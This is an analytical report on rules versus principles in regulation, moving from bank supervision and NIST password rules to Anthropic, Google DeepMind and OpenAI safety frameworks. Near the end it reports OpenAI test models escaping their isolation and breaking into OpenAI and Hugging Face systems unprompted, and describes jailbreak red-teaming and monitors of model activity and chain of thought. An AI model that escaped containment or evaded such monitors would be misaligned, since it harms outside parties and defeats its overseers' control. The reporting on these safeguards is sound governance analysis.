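Britain's Financial Services Authority regulated firms through thousands of pages of rules and eleven short principles, including a duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence". In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on the principles and on outcomes. That September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had depended heavily on short-term borrowing. A year later the government began a rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland that eventually took £45.5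 billion of public money.

The FSA published unusually frank accounts of its own part in this. Its 2008 review of Northern Rock found that supervisors had met with the bank too rarely and kept poor records. Its 2011 report on RBS found that only a handful of staff had supervised one of the world's largest banks. Supervisors had checked that banks had suitable processes and managers but rarely challenged their business strategies. The report also described political pressure for a "light touch". Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

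This doesn't settle whether the principles caused the failure. The rules on how much capital banks must hold were detailed and numerical but far too weak. American banks collapsed under a more rule-based system, while Canada's supervisor relied heavily on principles and no large Canadian bank failed. The FSA's accounts of the failure are better evidence about supervision than about how regulations should be worded. A principle that requires sound judgment needs officials with the time, skill and political backing to challenge a company's judgment, and the FSA was short of all three.

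Like the banks, frontier AI developers know far more about their products than their supervisors do, and they face rivals who profit by taking more risk. But they don't have the centuries of failures that banks could learn from.

### Password rules

Most people have used a website that requires a password with a capital letter, a number and a symbol, or had an employer that made them change their password every few months. The documents show a more complicated history than the usual account, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) imposed these rules and later withdrew them because they made passwords weaker.

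NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in 2004, set an outcome for password security. At its second security level, an attacker who knew only a user's name was allowed at most a 1 in 16,384 (2^14) chance of guessing the password during its lifetime. Designers could meet this target by combining longer passwords, character rules and limits on failed guesses. To help them, NIST estimated each password's entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which every extra bit doubles the guessing required. It gave an eight-character password 18 bits, plus 6 for mixing character types and 6 for passing a check against common words, for a total of 30. A system using such passwords therefore had to stop an attacker before 2^30 ÷ 2^14 = 2^16 guesses, or about 65,000.

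One of NIST's worked examples locked an account for a day after six wrong guesses and required a new password every two years. This allowed 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses, far below the limit. The user could have kept the password for almost 30 years without exceeding it. Staying under the limit therefore didn't require frequent changes, but administrators had another reason to require them, which was to lock out anyone who had already stolen a password.

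*Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) describes how agencies, companies and universities turned NIST's password advice into fixed rules on complexity and regular changes. NIST based the advice on thin evidence, admitting that it had little data on the passwords people choose, partly because system administrators were reluctant to share any. It predicted that users would put the capital letter first and the symbol last, but still credited passwords that mixed character types with 6 extra bits of entropy.

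Researchers got better data when criminals published stolen passwords. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran cracking attacks on several leaked collections, the largest containing more than 32 million passwords, and found that NIST's entropy scores were not a valid measure of how well passwords resist guessing. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied forced password changes using records from more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given a user's previous password and unlimited guesses on its own computer, their program found the new password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds per account on average. At a login page, it broke into 17 percent of accounts with an expected five guesses or fewer.

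These results show that forced changes often failed to lock out a thief. They don't show that the changes made passwords weaker, because Zhang and colleagues had no comparable group of users whose passwords never expired. When NIST explained its 2017 reversal, it said that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon. But *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues) surveyed users about their habits and, according to Apthorpe and colleagues, found that new passwords were usually about as secure as the old ones. The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) says only that requiring a mix of characters helped less than people had thought and placed a severe burden on users.

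NIST replaced the discredited rules with other specific rules rather than a broad principle, and the new rules rest on better evidence about how attackers work. The 2017 edition advised against both practices. The 2025 edition, by Temoshok and colleagues, forbids them and instead requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, a check against a list of common or stolen passwords, and a limit on failed attempts.

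Many organisations kept the old password rules. Apthorpe and colleagues examined 135 North American colleges and universities and found that forced changes and character rules were still common years after NIST had reversed its advice. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) covers 20,119 websites tested in December 2021, of which only 25 percent required at least eight characters, the minimum that most modern guidelines recommend. Some German companies had kept forced changes because other rules in their industry, such as finance, still required them.

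Of the five cases, password rules are the closest to AI misuse, because the attackers adapt and the defence depends on how people behave. Anyone who wrote a particular filter into AI rules today would be in much the same position as NIST in 2004, with a plausible mechanism and little data on how well it works in practice. But a bad password rule does damage on a smaller scale, usually exposing accounts one at a time, so NIST's mistake was tolerable for the thirteen years it lasted.

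### Conditions for success

Nuclear power and offshore oil have the best claims to success, and they used different mixtures of rules and principles. Most of what they had in common was not in the wording of their requirements.

| Condition | Evidence from the cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can judge the work and refuse permission | The HSE could reject a safety case; New Zealand's certifiers could not judge new wall systems | Partly: public institutes have skilled staff but mostly lack the power to stop a release |
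| Frequent small failures that people report and study | Offshore leaks; the missed warning from Davis-Besse in 1977 | Partly: small failures are common, but developers see most of them first |
| Hazards that stay similar for years | Reactors and platforms run for decades | No: models and methods of attack change within months |
| Companies that suffer from each other's accidents | American utilities feared that one meltdown would close them all | Uncertain: a disaster could bring restrictions on everyone, but rivals gain by releasing first |

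Governments can do the most about regulators' expertise and incident reporting. Schuett and colleagues already urge them to build up that expertise, and the FSA's experience suggests doing so before relying on principles. Incident reporting is easier to set up.

Reports of small failures help only if those failures resemble the large ones. Offshore leaks and explosions start in the same way, so regulators can learn something about the danger of an explosion by counting leaks. It is less clear how much AI regulators can learn from ordinary jailbreaks about the chance that someone will use a model to build a weapon. They may therefore receive thousands of incident reports and still know little about the risk that worries them most.

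## How have AI companies' frameworks moved between fixed safeguards and general aims?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework as soon as its leaders agree, while a government can take years to replace a bad rule. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the first, it tied detailed safeguards to levels of danger and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In the latest, it commits to keeping its existing safeguards, but for more dangerous models it mostly states aims, and it has dropped its general promise to pause.

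### Levels modelled on biosafety

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), patterned after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess computer, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this was because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

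Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model reached the next level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would therefore have to delay training or deployment until they were.

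Anthropic also set fixed rules for testing its models. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), evaluators originally had to test models every three months and spend 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. They also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model could grow considerably between tests without passing a threshold unnoticed.

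After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and thought the three extra days had produced better tests.

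Anyone with the test records could have found that the tests were late, so the deadline worked as a specific rule should. But a three-day delay was almost no evidence of whether the model was dangerous. The techniques missing from the tests mattered more, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make the model look safer than it is.

### Outcomes instead of lists

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced." The new version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. "ASL" now referred to a group of safeguards instead of a class of models, and separate capability thresholds determined which group a model needed.

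Anthropic's revised framework removed most of the numbers. Instead of running a fixed set of tests, evaluators had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using methods that matched the effort a real adversary would make. Full assessments were due every six months instead of every three, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

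The company also made the ASL-3 safeguards, in its own words, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It replaced a list of particular operational and technical measures with an overall standard for security and another for deployment, each with criteria for meeting it. One criterion for a model on general release was that the safeguards survive intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.

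Anthropic kept detailed controls in its plans for ASL-3, which it published on a web page the same day and called "non-binding descriptions". The plans included filters on user inputs and model outputs, approval by more than one person for access to the weights, and decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders. Some of these are as specific as anything in the EU's Code, but Anthropic could drop any of them without amending its policy, as long as the remaining safeguards still met the standard.

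In Version 2.1, which followed in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic said dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider every threshold whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

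### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Its only change narrowed the range of attackers the security standard had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

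Anthropic argued that the threat model didn't justify protection against these people. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons concerned amateurs, and the danger came from large numbers of them gaining access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on many topics, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so not protecting against them made little difference to the total risk. The other ASL-3 threshold concerned models that might sabotage the company's work from inside, which wouldn't require theft.

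This argument about amateurs is reasonable, but it depends on what a thief would do with the weights. An insider who published them would permanently give every amateur a model without filters. So Anthropic's case requires that such a leak be very unlikely, not just that few people could cause it.

The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning, because a company that narrows a standard a week before having to meet it invites the suspicion that it would otherwise have failed. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later described confusion inside the company about what ASL-3 security meant. Some staff thought it should protect the weights even from technical employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had always understood it to require less. Staff had interpreted the same outcome-based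 standard as two quite different targets, and Anthropic settled which one it meant just before the standard applied.

### Version 3.0 and biological weapons

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

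The table shows the effect on biological weapons, which the policy groups with chemical ones.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind | Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | Make a strong argument that use of the product or theft of the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
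| Help expert teams with more resources to make new and deadlier weapons | Anthropic expects to need ASL-4 standards, which it has not defined | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |

Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic developed for ASL-3, are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block material that could help someone build a weapon. Naming them made Anthropic's plan for existing dangers more specific than the outcome-based wording of 2024. Anthropic adds that "specifics may change", but only if the replacement is at least as strong. An outsider with access to both systems could test whether a new filter meets that condition.

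For deadlier weapons, the change went the other way. The old policy implied that Anthropic would not release such a model until it had built ASL-4 safeguards, whatever those turned out to be. Under the new one, it can release the model with protections about as strong as the current ones, applied to more topics. The new policy lists security near RAND's level 4, which is meant to withstand most state attackers, only as a recommendation. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it had found a list of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and would rather specify what kind of argument a developer should make.

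Asking for a strong argument is a general principle, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate, but until such bodies exist, each company judges its own.

Part of the old promise to wait survives in three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. The third commitment isn't limited to highly capable models. If any competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that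 Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't, which may be the most likely situation.

### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the required safeguards for future models with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

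By 19 October 2026, the roadmap had produced mixed but informative results, which Anthropic logs by date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* contains older wordings and deadlines.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic started two |
| Finish the first stage of those projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | Anthropic moved the May deadline to September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" both |
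| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic chose not to set a further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July, Anthropic said that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly complete |
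| Investigate attacks automatically; keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Make broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | In progress; Anthropic added goals for data centres and computing platforms |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its filters and compared it with the people it had offered rewards to between April and September. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight forbidden questions and three generations of filters, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The result also raises a doubt about the policy's commitment, because a filter as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers may no longer be robust enough if attackers build similar systems.

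The constitution goal tested whether Anthropic would grade itself harshly. Its staff had attacked their own methods for assessing a model's behaviour less extensively than planned. They had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic disclosed both facts and retired the goal 18 days after its deadline. Missing a legal deadline might bring a penalty, but the only consequence here was an embarrassing entry on a web page, which at least let outsiders see what the company had and hadn't done.

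For one of the security projects, a one-line result like "broadly achieved" would lead readers to overestimate what Anthropic had done. Anthropic had planned to simulate, on a small scale, how it would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. It built prototype computing environments and measured their effect on productivity, but largely left out the physical controls to focus on other work. This broke no promise, because Anthropic had said in advance that it might give the project a lower priority.

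Risk Reports have somewhat more force. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it commits to either follow that description or report the change. This process requirement can preserve specific safeguards, since anyone who wants to drop one must explain the decision later. Karnofsky had seen this happen with an earlier report on the ASL-3 safeguards, when colleagues considering a change would point out that they'd have to justify it in the next update.

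Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a practical example of an argument for safety. Its section on models that might act against the company's interests rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that any harm from known faults in their behaviour would be low. Later sections set out the limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can challenge each claim separately, which makes the argument easier to dispute than a bare assurance that the risk is acceptable. But the policy does not specify how strong the evidence for any of the claims must be.

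Anthropic may also go ahead with a model after concluding that the risk is high. If its justification depends heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must then describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

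### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 gave the Trust more say over outside review. The changes to two capability thresholds are more informative because they show that Anthropic still had to define danger after moving from lists of safeguards to arguments.

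The threshold for deadlier biological weapons changed in May. In February, it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, released in May, it has covered models that can replace scarce human expertise. The test uses a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it enables the team to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise have needed.

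The new definition is much easier to picture. It sets a higher bar for the AI, which must now replace a world-leading specialist rather than give significant help. But the weapon's consequences now only have to be comparable to those of COVID-19, where before they had to be far worse. The October edition of the roadmap still uses the February wording, so for some months Anthropic has had two public descriptions of the same danger.

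The threshold for automated AI research was harder to define. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. The difference is large because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve far less, because they would still be limited by other things, such as computing power.

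Version 3.4, in July, dealt with another case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but progress would otherwise have slowed, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times their cost, or if it plausibly contributes to doubling the rate of progress. A company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

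On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current. But the *Financial Times* had reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock-market flotation, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report.

### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed levels

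In 2023, Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would adopt stricter safeguards, publish its evidence of danger, and use that evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. By 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was high either, because passing such tests doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon.

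More elaborate tests were of limited help. Anthropic supported a long trial in which people carried out real laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. When in doubt, the company could adopt safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly expect rivals to take on the same burden because of evidence that it found inconclusive itself.

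Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that security level 5 is "currently not possible". This example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the safeguard that Anthropic moved to the industry column for biological weapons is closer to level 4. Karnofsky argues more directly that Anthropic could not have secured itself against states within about two years without pausing or doing something almost as drastic.

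These reasons rest on the claim that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Whether this is right depends mainly on how others would respond. A pause by a leading company could worry governments enough to act, but Karnofsky doubts that it would while the evidence remains ambiguous. He expects most people would see it as a false alarm. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has tried such a pause.

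Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, attributes the change more to faults in the old design than to politics. He says he had pushed for it for about a year, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time. His most important argument is that the old policy distorted risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause and badly damaged the company, so the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

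This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment with a vague condition and a drastic consequence. The people judging whether the condition has been met have a lot at stake, and the vagueness lets them reach the judgment they prefer. A drafter can make the condition clearer, make the consequence milder, or give the decision to somebody with less to lose. After failing to find a clear condition, Anthropic mainly made the consequence milder.

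Karnofsky also believes that the old policy's ASL-3 requirements led Anthropic to make its models far harder to jailbreak on weapons than it otherwise would have. The policy helped, in his view, because the work needed many teams with other priorities, and it showed them that the company's leaders wanted the work done. The effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, particularly limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it slow to copy a huge file of weights. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a sensible bet but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements. The ASL-4 requirements were so daunting and abstract that they produced little urgency. He concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, which is how he wanted the roadmap to work.

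### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics say that Anthropic dropped a binding promise just as it was about to apply. The dates support the claim about timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic says that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

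It is less clear whether the promise was binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through the policy's earlier versions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader and applied if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since that could easily happen, the promise had been conditional for well over a year. But the clause was in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

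Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They compare three options open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have rewarded it for understating how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They also point out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and that no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in as structured a way.

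They still have substantial concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report attracts much less attention than breaking a promise to pause. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's, and these companies might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. They argue that if collective action is really the obstacle, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation. They are also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

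A harsher critic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even if Anthropic keeps to everything it wrote, it has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. This overlooks the minimum level set for the ASL-3 protections, which does restrict what Anthropic can release. But his criticism is largely correct for the more dangerous models that worry him most.

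The old promise was probably weaker than its admirers believed, but it gave outsiders a simple test that the new documents lack. A company that released a model without the required safeguards would have had to break its word or invoke its escape clause. Outsiders can argue about a disappointing Risk Report, but there is no obvious point at which they can say the company has failed.

### Google DeepMind on the same threat

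Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and its fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A single level covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". This resembles Anthropic's threshold for amateurs, though DeepMind says less about who the people are and what they could do without the model.

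DeepMind is most specific about security. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for such a model, which is RAND's second level plus protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These protections "may include, for example", background checks for staff with sensitive access, an insider-threat team, isolated environments for processing untrusted data, and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour. DeepMind also says it follows RAND's goals and principles instead of the concrete measures in RAND's report, so a missing background check would not by itself breach the framework.

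DeepMind also justifies stopping at that level by arguing that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft, so stronger security would bring less benefit. Like Anthropic in its insider exclusion, DeepMind treats the thief and the eventual user as the same person and gives less weight to a capable thief who passes the model on.

For the released product, DeepMind's framework sets out a process and an aim. Developers build a set of safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users and patching jailbreaks. They test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and, if the model has reached the critical level, write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level". DeepMind doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't specify a minimum filter,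 whereas Anthropic commits to one at least as robust as an existing system.

Several provisions allow DeepMind to do less than it recommends. It may decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. In judging a release, it may consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Each judgment can be sensible on its own, but if every company makes them, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all others.

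Version 3.1 did add a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that could contribute to attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". These models need an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this addition and the stronger security level, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgment.

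The two companies now take similar positions on the hardest safeguards, and neither has promised to reach security level 4 alone. DeepMind recommends that level for models that can fully automate its AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic puts the same level in its industry column.

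## What happened when an OpenAI model crossed a threshold with no listed safeguards?

Unlike Anthropic, which had dropped this kind of promise, OpenAI still promised in its framework to halt development of any model that reached the highest capability threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached that threshold in cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model to the public.

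### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company rated models from low to critical in each area of risk, before and after safeguards, and committed to developing a model further only if its rating after safeguards was high or lower. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed the low and medium levels. OpenAI also stopped measuring safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately.

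The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

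Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Staff write a report that matches each route to harm with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leaders, then judges whether the safeguards are enough. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision.

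Appendix C of the framework gives examples of safeguards for High models. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, or restrict access to trusted customers. To guard against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, it might limit internet access, have another AI system watch the model's actions, or require human approval. OpenAI warns that these examples are not a definitive list. It is firmer about security, where it "will require" practices such as multi-factor authentication, staff on call at all hours and regular outside audits.

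*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch site, called the High standard "super vague". It argued that sufficiently minimizing risk would be the right test for any level of capability, so the standard doesn't specify what the High level requires. This is a fair criticism of the wording. The reports let readers check whether staff have missed a route to harm, but they don't establish how good a safeguard must be.

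The clause on less careful rivals lets OpenAI relax its requirements only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has released, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but they don't apply to the Advisory Group's ordinary decisions, in which it already considers the risk that other companies' models have created. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard because of a careless rival without announcing it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

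The framework gives no examples for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not explain whether "development" included testing and small training runs, or promise to publish the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

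### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to measure the models' full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

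日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives more of the history. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. An internal service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research produced their own reports. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

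OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before resuming it. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run involving tools. The company had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on the main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous.

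OpenAI later tested the safeguards that protected its public products in July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where it needed them. Testers had a good reason to weaken some of them, because they couldn't measure how well a model attacks if it refused to attack anything. But weakening those safeguards made isolation and monitoring more important, and neither would have interfered with the measurements.

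### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. It introduced stricter security controls, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

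On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company gave slightly different reasons for the pause. The announcement cited both Hugging Face and Astra, but OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, it described the pause as a response to the incident. These differences make it hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the framework.

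The new requirements were much more specific than anything in the framework. Code written by a model had to run in stronger sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet. Detectors inspected a model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examined the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the investigators found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerted staff, who were expected to pause the work unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

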